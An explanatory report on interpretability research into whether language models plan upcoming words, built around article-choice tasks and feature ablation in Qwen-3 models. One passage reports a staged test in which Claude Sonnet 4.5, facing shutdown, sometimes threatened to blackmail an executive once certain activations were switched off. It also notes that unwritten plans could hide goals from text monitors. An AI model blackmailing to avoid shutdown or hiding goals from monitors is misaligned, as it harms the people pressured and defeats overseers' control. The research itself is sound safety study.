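# Features for upcoming words in language models, and what ablating them does to the next token

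## What it means for a model to plan a word

Given the prompt "Someone who handles financial records is", a language model has to write "a" or "an" before it writes the noun. The correct article depends on the first sound of the next word, so the model needs "an" if that word will be "accountant" and "a" if it will be "bookkeeper", which fits the description about as well.

Larger models often write "an" here and go on to "accountant". At least two processes could produce that output, and the finished sentence alone doesn't show which one did. The model may already represent "accountant" internally when it reaches "is", and that representation may make "an" more likely. In that case "accountant" is a planned word, meaning a word that the model already represents but will only write later. Alternatively, the model may be improvising: it may have learned from its training text that phrases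 about financial records tend to precede "an", and choose the noun only when it is time to write it.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, looked inside Qwen-3, a family of openly available language models, to find out which process was at work. They found representations of "accountant" that help to produce "an". How much this finding shows depends on what such a representation is and how researchers identify one.

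### From text to next-word probabilities

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits $v$ into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(v_i)}{\sum_j \exp(v_j)}$$

A program picks a token on the basis of these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

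The relative probability of two tokens depends only on the difference between their logits. The ratio of the probability of "an" to that of "a" is $\exp(v_{an} - v_{a})$, so adding one to the logit of "an" multiplies that ratio by about 2.7. If the two articles share all the probability and "a" leads by one point, "an" has a probability of 27%. Adding two points to its logit raises this to 73% and makes "an" the most likely output. If "a" had led by ten points, the same change would have left "a" as the most likely output. It is therefore better to record probabilities than to note only which word came out.

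Nearly all current language models are transformers. For each token position, a transformer keeps a long list of numbers, a vector, which researchers call the residual stream. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes it as a shared memory that every layer reads from and writes to. Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information into a position from earlier positions, and the MLP (short for multi-layer perceptron) processes what has arrived at one position without looking at the others. In the notation of Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, slightly simplified, a layer does this to the vector $x$ at a given position:

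$$x_{mid} = x + \sum_{heads} attn(x), \qquad x_{next} = x_{mid} + MLP(x_{mid})$$

Each attention head and MLP adds its output to the existing vector, so the final vector is the sum of the token's starting vector and all of these outputs. An experimenter can remove or enlarge one term of that sum and run the rest of the model as usual.

After the last layer, the model rescales the final residual stream vector and multiplies it by a fixed matrix, called the unembedding, to get logits. Each token in the vocabulary has its own unembedding vector, and the token's logit is the dot product of that vector with the rescaled residual stream. A dot product is large when two vectors point the same way, so a layer raises the logit of "an" by adding a vector to the residual stream that points along the unembedding vector of "an".

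In the accountant prompt, the model predicts the next token from the vector at the last position, the one for "is". That vector initially encodes little more than the identity of the word "is". Attention then adds information from "financial" and "records", and the MLPs process it. Anything that influences the choice between "a" and "an" must affect this vector by the final layer, including any representation of "accountant" that plays a role in that choice.

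### Features and transcoders

An MLP contains many neurons, each of which holds one number for a given position. Looking for a single "accountant" neuron mostly fails, because single neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to many unrelated things. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual explanation, called superposition, which is that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons and so cannot give each concept its own neuron. Neurons are also seldom at zero, as Hanna and Ameisen note, so nearly all of them are active on any given prompt.

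Researchers look for features, which are learned directions in a model's activations (the numbers inside it as it runs). A feature is usually inactive and tends to become active for one concept. Because features are directions rather than neurons, there can be far more of them than there are entries in the activation vector.

To find features, researchers train an auxiliary network. An older design, the sparse autoencoder, takes the activations at one place in the model and learns to rebuild them from a small number of active features. Dunefsky and colleagues argued that this makes computations hard to trace through an MLP, because a feature before the MLP affects a feature after it through a huge number of neurons, each with its own nonlinear response. Their alternative, the transcoder, takes the MLP's input and predicts its output, using sparse features in between.

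A transcoder works in two steps. It first encodes the MLP's input $h$ as a list of feature activations $z$:

$$z = f(W_{enc}\,h + b_{enc})$$

Each row of $W_{enc}$ belongs to one feature. The dot product of that row with $h$ measures how far the input points in the feature's direction, and $b_{enc}$ shifts the threshold. The function $f$ is commonly ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero, so a feature with too little support stays silent. The second step decodes:

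$$\tilde{h}' = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}$$

Here $\tilde{h}'$ is the transcoder's estimate of the MLP's output. Each column of $W_{dec}$ is a feature's decoder vector. The estimate is the sum of these vectors, each multiplied by its feature's activation, plus the constant $b_{dec}$. If the accountant feature has an activation of zero, its decoder vector adds nothing to the sum.

Training changes only the transcoder, not the language model. Dunefsky and colleagues minimise the squared difference between the MLP's true output and the transcoder's estimate, plus the sum of the feature activations multiplied by a constant $\lambda$. A larger $\lambda$ gives fewer active features and a less accurate estimate. The list $z$ is much longer than the vector it encodes, which reduces the need to represent several concepts with one feature. The transcoders that Hanna and Ameisen used for Qwen-3 have 163,840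 features in each layer.

The transcoder never reproduces the MLP exactly. Its features leave out some of what the MLP does, and no one can interpret that remainder. So failing to find an accountant feature does not show that the model lacks a representation of "accountant", because the transcoder may have failed to capture it.

Features come without names. To label one, Hanna and Ameisen look at two things:

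- the texts on which the feature fires most strongly, out of a large collection;
- the tokens whose unembedding vectors have the highest and lowest dot products with the feature's decoder vector, which are the words it directly makes more or less likely.

A feature that fires on passages about bookkeeping and audits, and whose decoder vector promotes "accountant", would get the label "accountant". If that feature is active at the token "is", before "accountant" has appeared anywhere in the text, it is a candidate planning feature, meaning one that represents a planned word before the model outputs it.

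A feature's label is best treated as a guess, to be checked by changing the feature and seeing what happens to the output. Dunefsky and colleagues mixed 50 random features from a transcoder on Pythia-410M, a small research model, with 50 from a sparse autoencoder. They then judged each feature by the texts that activated it most strongly, without knowing where it came from. They found a recognisable pattern in 41 of the transcoder features, a possible one in eight, and none in one. For the autoencoder, the counts were 38, eight and four. These results are encouraging, but the researchers did the judging themselves, and it is easier to see some pattern in a feature's strongest texts than to describe correctly everything the feature responds to. Lindsey and colleagues warn that their own short labels are very rough and leave out considerable detail.

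### Changing activations and reading them

Ablation sets a feature's activation to zero and observes how the output changes. Boosting multiplies the activation, for instance by five. For both, Hanna and Ameisen keep the original MLP running and add a correction to its output:

$$\Delta = W_{dec}(z' - z)$$

where $z$ holds the original activations and $z'$ the edited ones. If one feature has activation $z_i$ and decoder vector $d_i$, ablating it adds $-z_i d_i$, and boosting it fivefold adds $4 z_i d_i$. The parts of the MLP's output that the transcoder failed to capture stay as they were, so the experiment tests the real model and not the copy.

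Time's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* describes a well-known case of boosting. Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and Claude then mentioned the bridge in its answers even when the question was unrelated.

Steering adds a chosen direction to the model's activations, or scales features, to shift the output in a particular way. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) gives the common additive form as $h' = h + \alpha v$, where $v$ is the direction and $\alpha$ sets the strength. Ablation and boosting fit the same formula, with the feature's decoder vector as $v$ and a strength that depends on how active the feature already was. Because boosting multiplies the feature's existing activation, it has no effect on an inactive feature, whereas additive steering can insert a direction that was absent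 from the run.

Activation patching replaces activations in one run of the model with those from another. An experimenter could run the model on a description of a biologist, copy the vector at "is", and paste it at the same place in a run on a description of an accountant. If the model now gives "a" a higher probability than "an", the pasted vector carried information that determines the article.

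A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property from a model's activations, such as which noun the model will write three tokens later. Because a probe changes nothing in the model, its success shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, treats this as a basic limit on what decoding can establish. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, found an example of this. They probed three model families for the coming rhyme in a couplet and could decode it at the line break, more clearly in larger models. But when they patched the activations there, only one model, Gemma-3-27B, turned out to depend on them.

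### Why the question matters

Standard language model training doesn't explicitly reward planning. It adjusts the model to raise the probability of each token in real text, given the tokens before it. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) describes teacher forcing, in which the model always gets the true preceding text as context, whatever it would have written itself. Suppose the training text reads "is an accountant" and the model gives "an" a low probability. The model is penalized for that one token, but it still receives "an" as context and can use it to predict "accountant". Hanna and Ameisen, drawing on earlier work by Bachmann and Nagarajan, suggest that teacher forcing weakens the pressure to plan.

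Models can still form representations of later words. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) splits the training signal behind a feature at a given position into three parts. In direct learning, the feature helps predict the next token. In pre-caching, later positions use the feature through attention to improve their own predictions, so training reinforces computing it early. Circuit sharing occurs because a transformer applies the same parameters at every position, so a feature that is useful at one position also appears at others where it has no immediate use.

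Direct learning is enough for the accountant prompt, because representing "accountant" at "is" improves the prediction of the very next token, "an". Choosing the article is therefore close to the easiest case for planning, and a positive result there is weak evidence of planning in sentences where the preparation has to start ten words earlier.

Only recently, it was still unclear whether models prepare for later tokens at all. In *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) tested for this preparation, which they call pre-caching, using "myopic" training, which blocks the signal that would reward a position for helping later ones. Their results suggested little pre-caching in models the size of GPT-2 and more in larger ones. *Thinking into the Future* (2026) instead describes a method for building lookahead into a model. The model runs several steps ahead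 internally before it chooses a token, and those steps are trained against the real continuation. The paper reports gains on mazes and Sudoku.

Planning also matters for safety, because people who supervise a model mostly read what it writes and would miss a plan that stays in the activations. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) makes this point about the company's own models and gives an example. The researchers staged a scenario in which Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as an email assistant, learned that an executive was having an affair and also meant to shut the model down. The model did not blackmail the executive. Before it wrote anything, a tool that lists the words its activations make more likely later on showed "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers switched off those activation patterns and others like them, the model sometimes did threaten blackmail. Its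 original good behaviour therefore depended partly on patterns that someone reading only the output would have missed.

This is one company's account of its own model in a contrived setting, and "fake" is closer to an assessment of the situation than to a word the model was about to write. It is better evidence that output leaves out things that steer behaviour than that models plan particular words. Hanna and Ameisen raise the related worry that unwritten planning could let a model pursue a hidden goal without alerting anyone who monitors its text, though they saw little complex planning in Qwen-3 models of up to 14 billion parameters. With "accountant", the experimenter knows which word to look for, but a hidden goal may not correspond to a single word. Hanna and Ameisen expect that tracing such a goal would mean starting from something broader, such as the model's decision to refuse a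 request.

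## Stating the claim so that an experiment can refute it

Hanna and Ameisen count a model as planning a word only if it has an internal representation of that word that causes the model both to write the word later, with at least one other token in between (forward planning), and to write a context that licenses the word, meaning one in which the word fits (backward planning). An earlier version of their paper, *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?*, calls this definition "stringent", and it is stricter than most previous definitions.

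If a model planned "accountant" in the accountant prompt, some representation active at "is" must raise the probability of "an" as the next token and of "accountant" as the token after that.

Hanna and Ameisen illustrate a failure with the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model may already have an active "Austin" feature when it reaches "Texas", and ablating that feature may stop the model from writing "Austin" two tokens later, which would be forward planning. But the model can predict the intervening "is" without knowing which city is the capital. Unless the "Austin" feature also makes "is" more likely, the model has only retrieved a fact early.

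The claim about "accountant" can fail in the same way. Suppose an experimenter ablates the "accountant" features at "is". If the probability of "an" does not change, those features play no part in choosing the article, and there is no backward planning. If the model is as likely as before to produce "accountant" after "an", there is no forward planning.

The second check only works if the experimenter supplies "an" by hand. An ablation that changes the article to "a" will also remove "accountant" from the output, because "a accountant" is ungrammatical. The loss of "accountant" would then show only that the features affect the article.

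### Criteria for running the test on many prompts

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, drew up a similar test that a program can largely run by itself. It uses sparse autoencoder features and has two parts. A feature passes the first part, future-token encoding, if the later word is among the $K$ tokens that its decoder vector promotes most. For the second part, precursor influence, the experimenter subtracts a multiple of that vector from the residual stream at an early position and lets the model write on from there. The feature passes if this

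- changes the next token,
- changes at least one token between that one and the later word, and
- removes the later word from the output.

A feature that passes both parts gets the verdict "planning". The verdict is "improvisation" if the feature encodes the later word but influences the output only at the step where the model writes that word. A feature that encodes no later word is "neither", although it may do necessary work, such as tracking syntax.

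The last verdict, "can't say", covers two situations. In the first, the later word already appears in the prompt, so the model may just be attending to it there. In one programming task, some features promoted the later word "for", and suppressing them broke the code. Both criteria held, but "for" was also in the prompt. In the second situation, the intervention turns the output into nonsense, so the later word may be missing only because the intervention damaged the model. Anyone judging an ablation result should check for both problems, whichever definition the experiment uses.

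These criteria, read literally, exclude the accountant prompt, because there is no token between "an" and "accountant" that could change. Nainani and colleagues write that the criteria work at any distance of one token or more, so they presumably don't require a change in an intervening token here. The remaining criteria are fairly weak, since a feature that turns "an" into "a" will usually remove "accountant" as well.

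The criteria also don't require the tokens in between to lead up to the later word. A feature with some general influence on the sentence could change its direction so that the later word no longer appears. Hanna and Ameisen exclude this by requiring a context that licenses the word, but they concede that licensing is hard to measure. It is easy to measure for articles, because grammar determines which one fits, but much less clear for the first six words of a line of verse.

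Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, call planning successful when the early representation helps to cause the later word and the words in between make that word more likely. To test the second condition in a rhyming couplet, they delete the first line, keep the second line without its last word, and count how often the model still completes it with a word from the intended rhyme family. If it does so more often than chance, the remaining words make the rhyme more likely. Their terms differ a little from Hanna and Ameisen's. Maar and colleagues use "forward planning" to mean only that the model creates a representation of some property of the later word, and they add the causal requirement for "successful" planning. In this report, "forward planning" always includes the causal requirement.

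### Why reading out a later word is too weak

Much of the earlier research only tested whether a later word could be read out of the model's activations. Hanna and Ameisen give the counterexample of a model that prints 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe applied at "4" could probably predict "6", "8" and "10", because the current number determines all the later ones. But the model only needs a rule for adding two. The probe would succeed because the text is regular, and ordinary language is often regular too.

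Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Future Lens*, showed how much information about later tokens a single vector can contain. In one experiment on GPT-J-6B, an open model with six billion parameters, they took the vector at the end of "Madison Square Garden is located in" and transplanted it into the model while it was processing an unrelated phrase. If the vector encodes the upcoming words, the model should continue with "New York City". This worked best when they replaced the unrelated phrase with a prefix trained for this task. At the best layers, they could then recover later tokens with more than 48% accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a baseline that predicts each token only from the one before it.

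This is more than a probe can show, because the model itself used the transplanted vector. But the model also received the tokens in between, so "New" was already in its input when it had to produce "York". The test set also included only positions where the model had predicted the next token correctly, which favours predictable text. The experiment did not test whether information about "York" had helped to produce "New", which backward planning would require. Hanna and Ameisen point out that Pal and colleagues did not call their finding planning.

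Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, did use the word. They trained probes on the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, to predict six properties of the response:

- its length;
- the number of reasoning steps;
- which animal appears in a story;
- which option the model picks in a multiple-choice question after reasoning about it;
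- whether its answer to a hard question is correct;
- whether it takes the factually correct side on a given statement.

The probes beat chance on all six, including on datasets they weren't trained on. Within a model family, they did better on larger models. This success already counts as planning under Dong and colleagues' definition.

However, many of these properties follow from the prompt. A request for an essay predicts a long response, and a hard exam question predicts a wrong answer. A probe that recognised hard questions would score well even if the model never used that information.

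Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025), in *ParaScopes*, defined the standard explicitly as the Decodability Hypothesis. Under this definition, a model plans at some scale, such as a paragraph, if one can decode information about content of that scale from its activations before the model writes it. They acknowledge that a sufficiently complex probe might infer a plan from correlations when the model has none, and that a failed probe does not show that the model has no plan.

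Pochinkov and colleagues tested this at the blank line between two paragraphs, using Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model. They tried to reconstruct the coming paragraph from the activations there, and measured how similar the result was to the real one. Text generated from an empty context scored 0.20, and a fresh continuation from the full context scored 0.82. Their two reconstruction methods scored 0.43 and 0.55. Giving the model the first five tokens of the real paragraph scored 0.50, so the activations carried about as much information as those five tokens. In Gemma-2-9B, similarity to the next paragraph averaged 0.12 before the break and 0.48 at it, so the tokens before the break revealed little about the next paragraph's topic. They conclude that the model is relatively short-sighted.

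In another of their experiments, the prompt named the topic of the second paragraph. Recovering that topic at the paragraph break shows that the model retained information from its instructions. This result would count as "can't say" under Nainani and colleagues' rule about words in the prompt.

*Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, to estimate how far ahead the computation before the first output token reaches. On text from an artificial grammar, that computation held information mainly about the next few tokens. On path-finding puzzles, it also held a relatively large amount of information about later tokens. That seems plausible, since the first step of a route depends on where the route has to end. But mutual information measures association, and a model that prints even numbers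 would have plenty of it even if it didn't plan ahead.

### Testing a probe's finding by patching

Hanna and Ameisen took one of Dong and colleagues' six properties, the animal in a story, and tested whether the information the probe finds has any effect. They gave each model the first sentences of 1,000 stories from TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and asked it to add one sentence introducing a new animal. They kept the prompts that led to one of the four most common animals, which usually left 600 or more prompts. Then they trained a probe to predict the animal from the activations at the last token of the prompt.

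For Llama-3 8B, one of the models Dong and colleagues used, the probe reached an F1 score of 0.6 to 0.7 at every layer except the first. F1 combines how often the probe is right when it names an animal with the share of that animal's cases it finds. Random guessing among four equally common animals would score about 0.25. The probes for Qwen-3 8B and 32B came close to 0.6, and those for the other Qwen-3 models stayed below 0.5. So the original finding held up for Llama-3 and for some of the Qwen-3 models.

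Hanna and Ameisen then tested causation by pairing each prompt with another that had led to a different animal. They copied the activations at the second prompt's last token, at every layer, and patched them into the run on the first prompt. If the activations at that position determine the animal, the first story should now get the second story's animal. For every model tested, this happened in fewer than 10% of cases, and the animal changed at all in fewer than 30%. They could not patch Qwen-3 32B because their software did not support it.

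The patch replaced everything at the last position, so the result does not depend on having found the right layer or feature there. But it left all earlier positions unchanged, so the model could still attend to the story's original first sentence and arrive at the same animal. Hanna and Ameisen note that if several features help plan the animal, an experimenter would have to change all of them to see a strong effect. They also note that patching worked better on Llama-3 8B than on the other models, which makes the result somewhat less damaging to Dong and colleagues' claim. The experiment is good evidence that the last prompt token alone does not determine the animal, but it does not exclude a plan spread over several positions.

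Hanna and Ameisen have another reason to doubt that the models were planning. In one continuation, "a small, curious fox" runs into a garage. Many animals are small and curious, so even if a "fox" representation was active from the start, it had little visible effect on the words before "fox". Backward planning would be hard to detect in a sentence like this, and there may not be any.

### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

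If a model represents something that turns out to be useful later, one can also ask why the model computes it. In *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine distinguish two explanations. In pre-caching, the model computes something only for the sake of a later prediction. In breadcrumbs, it computes only what it needs for the current prediction, and this happens to help later as well.

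"Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?" tests whether models compute features specifically for later tokens (pre-caching) or whether the features they compute for the current token also happen to help with later ones (breadcrumbs). It compares ordinary models with models trained myopically, meaning that the loss on later tokens does not train the computation at earlier positions. The difference in loss between the two is called the myopia gap, and a large gap means that pre-caching matters.

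They first built an artificial task in which it should matter. At each position $n$, the model receives a random number $x_n$ and a switch $z_n$, which is either 0 or 1, and has to output

$$y_n = z_n \sum_{i=1}^{10} \sin(10\,x_{n-i}) + (1 - z_n)\,x_n$$

When the switch is off, the answer is $x_n$. When it is on, the model needs the sines of the ten previous numbers. Computing ten sines at once is hard for a small model. It is much easier to compute one sine at each position, before it is needed, and add them up later. Two-layer models with ordinary training learned to do this. With the switch on 30% of the time, their normalised loss was 0.003. Myopic models had a loss of 1.03, not much better than the 1.26 for always answering zero.

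The result for ordinary text was very different. A GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters reached a loss of 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training. A version that could not use any earlier tokens had a loss of 5.33. Myopic training therefore preserved about 94% of the benefit of context, which supports the breadcrumbs explanation for small models. The gap between ordinary and myopic training grew with size in the Pythia models, which had up to 2.8 billion parameters. Wu, Morris and Levine continued training existing Pythia models, so the myopic versions had started out with ordinary training.

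Rofin and colleagues ablated individual features in Gemma 2 2B, each at one position, and divided each feature's effect on all later predictions by its effect on the next one. Features with a high ratio are the best candidates for pre-caching. They also trained linear maps to predict tokens up to five places further ahead, and checked which features these maps relied on. If pre-caching makes later tokens predictable, the maps should rely on the features with high ratios, but the correlation between a feature's ratio and the maps' reliance on it was negative. Rofin and colleagues consider this strong evidence for breadcrumbs and conclude that look-ahead in language models does not come from implicit planning.

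That conclusion depends on what "planning" means. An "accountant" feature at "is" helps with the current prediction, "an". If the model reuses the feature to write "accountant", the feature is a breadcrumb, and it also meets both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions. The "Austin" feature at "Texas" looks more like pre-caching because it does not help to predict "is", and it fails the second condition for the same reason. So evidence for breadcrumbs counts against the idea that models give up some accuracy now to do better later, but not against planned words.

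### What accurate prediction already requires

A sceptic can argue that the article result is no more than what one should expect from a good next-token predictor. Suppose that the next two words are certain to be an article and a noun. The article is "an" exactly when the noun begins with a vowel sound, so

$$P(\text{an}) = \sum_{w \,\in\, \text{vowel-sound nouns}} P(w)$$

where $P(w)$ is the probability that the noun will be $w$. Here is an example with invented numbers:

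| Noun | Probability | Article |
|---|---|---|
| accountant | 0.55 | an |
| auditor | 0.15 | an |
| bookkeeper | 0.20 | a |
| clerk | 0.10 | a |

The probability of "an" is 0.55 + 0.15 = 0.70, and the probability of "a" is 0.30. If an adjective can come before the noun, as in "an experienced bookkeeper", the sum is over the possible words immediately after the article, and the argument is unchanged.

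Standard training rewards a model for giving "an" a probability of 0.70 here. An obvious way to reach that probability is to work out which nouns are likely, so direct learning alone could produce features for "accountant" and "auditor" at the word "is".

The sceptic's account also predicts the result of an ablation. If we remove "accountant" from the table and the remaining nouns keep their relative probabilities, the probability of "an" falls to 0.15/0.45, or 0.33. So a model that only adds up probabilities over nouns would also become less likely to write "an" when an experimenter ablates its "accountant" features. Showing that "an" makes "accountant" more likely, which is part of what Maar and colleagues require, would not refute the sceptic either, because the same would be true of any accurate predictor. After "an", the probability of "accountant" rises from 0.55 to 0.55/0.70, or 0.79.

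The sceptic is right about all of this, but the formula gives only the correct probability, not how a model arrives at it. An improvising model could also reach 0.70, and ablating noun features would then leave the article unchanged. To call "accountant" a planned word is to make two claims that an intervention can test: the model uses a representation of the noun to choose the article, and the same representation later helps it write the noun.

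The claim can hold even if the model has not decided on a noun. If the invented numbers were 0.40 for "bookkeeper", 0.35 for "accountant" and 0.25 for "auditor", the most likely noun would take "a", but "an" would have a probability of 0.60. A model that had committed to its most likely noun would write "a", while one that added up the probabilities for each article would favour "an". Noun features influence the article in both models, so both could satisfy Hanna and Ameisen's conditions. A planned word in their sense may be one of several candidates that are active together, each making its own article more likely. The conditions also don't require the model to compare alternatives or reason through a series of steps.

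The sceptic's formula extends to longer spans, since the probability of any next token is the sum of the probabilities of all continuations that begin with it. The sum may cover a few dozen plausible nouns for an article, but for the first word of a line of verse it covers more continuations than a model could represent one by one. To predict that word accurately, a model would need a shortcut. Representing the rhyme word in advance is one possible shortcut, but the formula doesn't imply that a model has learned it.

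## Building a task in which the later word fixes the next one

To test the claim about "accountant" on more than one sentence, an experimenter needs many prompts with the same structure. Each prompt should strongly suggest one content word that grammatically needs a function word before it, and the form of the function word should depend on the content word. Both forms should be grammatical after the prompt, as "a" and "an" are after the accountant prompt.

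Hanna and Ameisen built three such tasks from patterns that probably appeared often in language models' training data, because models tend to do better on familiar material.

| Task | Example prompt | Correct next word | Expected word after it | Items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a/an | Someone who handles financial records is | an | accountant | 458 |
| is/are | There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there | is | 1 | 360 |
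| el/la | El animal marino con ocho tentáculos es | el | pulpo | 411 |

The Spanish prompt means "The marine animal with eight tentacles is", and "el pulpo" is "the octopus".

### The a/an items

The article task covers 108 professions and 350 concrete nouns, each with a short description. Claude 4 Sonnet wrote the descriptions, and Hanna and Ameisen checked them by hand and rewrote some, for instance because they were too vague. In total, 353 items take "a" (86 professions and 267 other nouns) and 105 take "an" (22 professions and 83 other nouns).

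Vague descriptions do more damage to the "an" items. Suppose a model gives the expected noun a probability of $p$, and the remaining probability goes to other nouns, 23% of which take "an", as in the dataset. On an "an" item, the correct probability of "an" is then

$$P(\text{an}) = p + 0.23\,(1 - p)$$

The probability of "an" is above one half only if $p$ is above about 0.35. With $p$ at 0.30, "an" has a probability of 0.46, so a perfect predictor would write "a" even if "accountant" were its most likely noun. On an "a" item with the same $p$, the probability of "a" is 0.84. A model can therefore fail on "an" items just because the descriptions leave it unsure of the noun, even if it links nouns to articles perfectly.

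A competing noun does no harm if it takes the same article. "An institution that awards degrees is" could lead to "university" or "college", and both take "a". "Accountant" is riskier because it takes "an", while "bookkeeper" takes "a". The simplest check is to let the model finish the phrase and see which noun it writes.

Spelling can also mislead, because the article depends on the sound of the next word. "University" takes "a" because it starts with a "y" sound, and "hour" takes "an" because its "h" is silent. Among professions, "usher" takes "an" and "urologist" takes "a". A script that chose the correct article by first letter would mark right answers on these words as errors. A pronouncing dictionary avoids most of these mistakes, although "herb" usually takes "an" in American English and "a" in British English. Such words are still worth including because a language model has to learn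 from text alone which article goes with which word, and one that writes both "an hour" and "a university" can't be relying on the first letter alone.

When given only a description, the Qwen-3 models did not follow the format and wrote something other than an article such as "a" or "an". Hanna and Ameisen therefore put one randomly chosen item, with its answer, before each prompt. For example, one prompt starts with "Someone who provides treatment for physical or mental conditions is a therapist", and the model has to continue "Someone who heals sick pets is". The model continues the text directly rather than replying as it would in a chat.

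The worked example could bias the result, because a model could copy its article. Most items take "a", so most of the examples do too, and copying would improve the model's results on "a" items and worsen them on "an" items. In the accountant prompt that Hanna and Ameisen analyse in detail, the worked example is about "a biologist", but Qwen-3 14B still writes "an", so it did not copy the article there. Anyone repeating the test could check for copying by comparing results after "a" examples with results after "an" examples.

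Psychologists had already used the same contrast to test whether human readers anticipate nouns. In 2005, DeLong, Urbach and Kutas showed people sentences such as "The day was breezy so the boy went outside to fly", followed by "a kite" or "an airplane". They recorded the N400, an electrical brain response that is weaker when a word is easier to process. It was weaker for more predictable nouns and for more predictable articles, which they took as evidence that readers had anticipated the noun, including its first sound. Nieuwland, Politzer-Ahles and colleagues (2018), in *Large-scale replication study reveals a limit on probabilistic prediction in language comprehension*, repeated the experiment in nine laboratories with 334 participants. The N400 differed by 2.22 microvolts between completely unexpected and completely expected nouns, but by only 0.29 for articles (95% confidence interval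 −0.08 to 0.67), so any article effect is probably much smaller than the original study reported. The question is still open. Yan and colleagues reanalysed the replication data using the logarithm of predictability, and one analysis found a small but statistically significant article effect. A review, *Evaluating the compatibility of predictive coding as a model of linguistic predictability*, identifies differences in method that may make the replication less reliable. Husband (2022), in *Prediction in the maze*, reported evidence of anticipation from a different task, in which readers choose each next word from two options.

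Nieuwland and colleagues suggest that the article effect might be hard to find because "an" does not rule out "kite". The sentence could continue with "an old kite". In two large collections of English text, a noun came directly after "a" or "an" only 33% of the time. Similarly, a language model about to write "a certified accountant" is right to start with "a", but the scoring would count this as an error. The worked example probably makes such cases rarer, because its answer has no adjective.

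### The is/are and el/la items

The other two tasks largely avoid the adjective problem. "There is only 1" needs "is" just as "there is 1" does, and a Spanish article normally agrees with the gender of its noun even if an adjective comes between them.

Hanna and Ameisen generated the verb items with a program. It subtracts one number from a larger one, both between 1 and 9, and picks an animal from a list of ten. There are 36 such pairs, so the 360 items presumably combine every pair with every animal. Eight pairs leave exactly one animal, which would make 80 "is" items and 280 "are" items.

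The full prompt is an instruction to repeat and complete a short text, such as "At first there were 2 cats. Then, 1 went away. Now, there". This worked better than having the model continue the text without repeating it. The prompt also switches off Qwen-3's reasoning mode, in which the model could have written the answer before generating the verb.

Each subtraction in this task has only one answer, so no second noun competes with the expected one. But the cat example has a flaw, since its answer, 1, is already in the prompt as the number of cats that left. Under Nainani and colleagues' rule about words in the prompt, this item would count as "can't say". The same problem arises whenever exactly half the animals leave, as they do in four of the 36 pairs. Only one of those four calls for "is", so an experimenter could drop them all and lose few of the important items.

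The verb also depends only on whether one animal is left or more than one, so a model could correctly write "are" without having worked out whether three or four dogs remain. The "is" items are more informative, because "is" is correct only when exactly one animal is left. They are also harder, since the prompt has just used the plural "there were", and a model that followed this pattern would write "there are".

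The Spanish task has 223 nouns that take "el" and 188 that take "la". Claude 4 Sonnet wrote these descriptions as well, and each prompt again starts with a worked example. Feminine nouns that begin with a stressed "a" sound, such as "águila" (eagle), take "el" in the singular, so the correct answer has to be based on the article the noun takes rather than its gender.

Hanna and Ameisen also tried ten Chinese sentences in which the noun determines the measure word before it, much as "bread" takes "loaf" in English.

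### Why overall accuracy misleads

A model that writes "a" on every item of the article task gets 353 of 458 right, or 77%, without using the noun. Hanna and Ameisen therefore report recall for each article separately. Recall of "an" is the share of "an" items on which the model predicts "an" as the next token.

Here are three invented models to show the difference:

| Model | Recall of "a" | Recall of "an" | Overall accuracy |
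|---|---|---|---|
| Always writes "a" | 100% | 0% | 77% |
| Writes "an" only occasionally | 100% | 20% | 82% |
| Usually fits the article to the noun | 80% | 80% | 80% |

The second model has the highest overall accuracy, although it misses four out of five "an" items. The third model is much better at choosing the article the noun requires, but only the separate recalls for "a" and "an" show this. Both recalls are necessary, because a model that always wrote "an" would have perfect recall of "an".

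The "an" items are more informative because "a" is the more common article in English, so a model that ignored the noun would mostly write "a" and get nearly all the "a" items right. To write "an" on the right items, a model needs some information that points to "an", although an improvising model could have that information too.

In the Spanish task, a model that always wrote "el" would score only 54%, so overall accuracy is less misleading there. But calculating recall separately for each article still shows whether a model favours one.

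### Results by model size

Hanna and Ameisen ran the tasks on Qwen-3 models with between 0.6 billion and 32 billion parameters. On the article task, every model had a recall above 0.8 for "a". Recall for "an" was zero in the 0.6B and 1.7B models, which always predicted "a". It rose steadily through the 4B and 8B models and passed 0.8 at 14B. Only the models with at least 14 billion parameters succeeded consistently.

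The results on the verb task were similar, but the improvement came at a smaller model size. All the models did well on "are". The two smallest failed on "is", and the 4B model scored just below chance. Models of 8B and above had perfect recall of "is".

The test items may explain part of the gap between the two tasks. A subtraction has only one answer, but several nouns can fit a description, and when the noun is uncertain, "a" is the safer prediction. The 8B model's lower recall of "an" could therefore reflect uncertainty about the noun as well as a weaker link from noun to article.

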